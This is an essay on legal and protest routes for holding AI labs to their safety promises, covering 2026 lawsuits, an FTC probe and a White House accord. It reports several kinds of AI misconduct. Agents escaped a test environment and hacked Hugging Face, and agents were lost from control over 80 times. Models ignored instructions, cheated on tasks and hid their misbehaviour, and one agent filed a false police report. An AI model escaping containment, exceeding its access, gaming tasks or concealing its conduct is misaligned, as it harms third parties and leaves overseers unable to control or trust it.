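A more serious charge followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in OpenAI's framework. Calvin pointed out that at this level the framework requires safeguards before OpenAI can continue development.

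For pause advocates, the most valuable promise a lab can make in its safety framework is a promise to stop. SB 53 gives the state a way to enforce that promise, at least until the lab rewrites the framework.

State officials relied on broader laws. In a letter dated 4 August, state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI it might have violated consumer-protection and privacy statutes. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit makes one claim under the Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

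Part of the case is about promises. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI's statements about safety and security were deceptive because the company was training models that ignored instructions, cheated on tasks and hid their misbehaviour. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from these practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

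If Bonta wins, a court order could restrict how OpenAI develops and tests dangerous models, which would matter far more to pause advocates than a model card published on time. The company's promises help him because they are public. When Florida sued OpenAI under the state's law against deceptive practices, the Attorney General's Office wrote that it had personal knowledge of the company's public statements, and made its other allegations on "information and belief".

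In November, Irreplaceable's education fund, Public Citizen and two other organisations also asked a court in San Francisco for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face hack, then lists other incidents, such as an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. As private plaintiffs, the groups may first have to convince the judge that they lost money or property. But suing five companies at once makes it harder for any of them to complain of being singled out, and the suit shows that a group can hold street protests for a freeze while asking a court to enforce existing law.

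The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs to identify dangers to consumers, according to a Reuters report relayed in Observator News' *Investigaţie deschisă asupra OpenAI de procurorul general al Californiei*.

None of this shows that protests about broken promises brought the law closer. The hack set off the state investigations. When Bonta and attorneys general from both parties urged Congress in September to regulate large AI models, they cited security incidents at several labs and insiders' warnings about the pace of development, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors could then use old promises in their investigations. A protest may help indirectly by establishing exactly what a company said and when, before anyone knows that it will matter in court.

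Officials can also obtain promises when a company needs something from them. Bonta investigated OpenAI's restructuring plans for a year and a half and negotiated concessions before the company restructured in October 2025. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists among the concessions an assurance that OpenAI would prioritise safety. The hack nine months later suggests that a general assurance may achieve little, even when a company gives it to a powerful official.

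### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed an accord on "super intelligence" with Donald Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary statement of principles that holds the companies to "robust internal controls". The accord also covers an external auditor and a board committee.

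The accord gives protesters advantages they lacked in 2025. Named people signed it publicly, so campaigners know whom to address. The signatories include Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, whose companies PauseAI had ignored, according to critics of the letter to Hassabis. The promise on auditors is also fairly easy to check. Campaigners can ask each company who its auditor is, when the auditor started, what it may inspect and whether its findings will be public.

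"Robust" is much less useful, because a company can call almost any controls robust. Protesters also can't expect much help from the president if a company ignores the accord, since he has pushed back against the idea of slowing AI development. State attorneys general may be a better audience. If a company falsely tells the public that it complies with the accord, an attorney general could argue that it has deceived the public, and the voluntary accord would then have legal consequences.

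Malhotra and colleagues' results suggest that the accord could weaken support for legislation, because it covers most of the leading American labs at once. So far, though, it has not stopped states from acting. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI the same week the executives signed, and sued the company less than two months later. In Washington, the accord's effect is hard to separate from earlier opposition, because the year before, Trump had signed an order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws.

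Protesters will also find it harder to argue for legislation from the accord than from the White House commitments of 2023. The Biden administration called those commitments a first step towards binding obligations, so anyone who complained about a breach could point out that the government had always meant to legislate. The new accord comes from a president who has tried to prevent such laws. If protesters only ask the companies to honour it, they will be defending his preferred alternative to legislation, so they would do better to also demand a law making the audits compulsory in the same press release.
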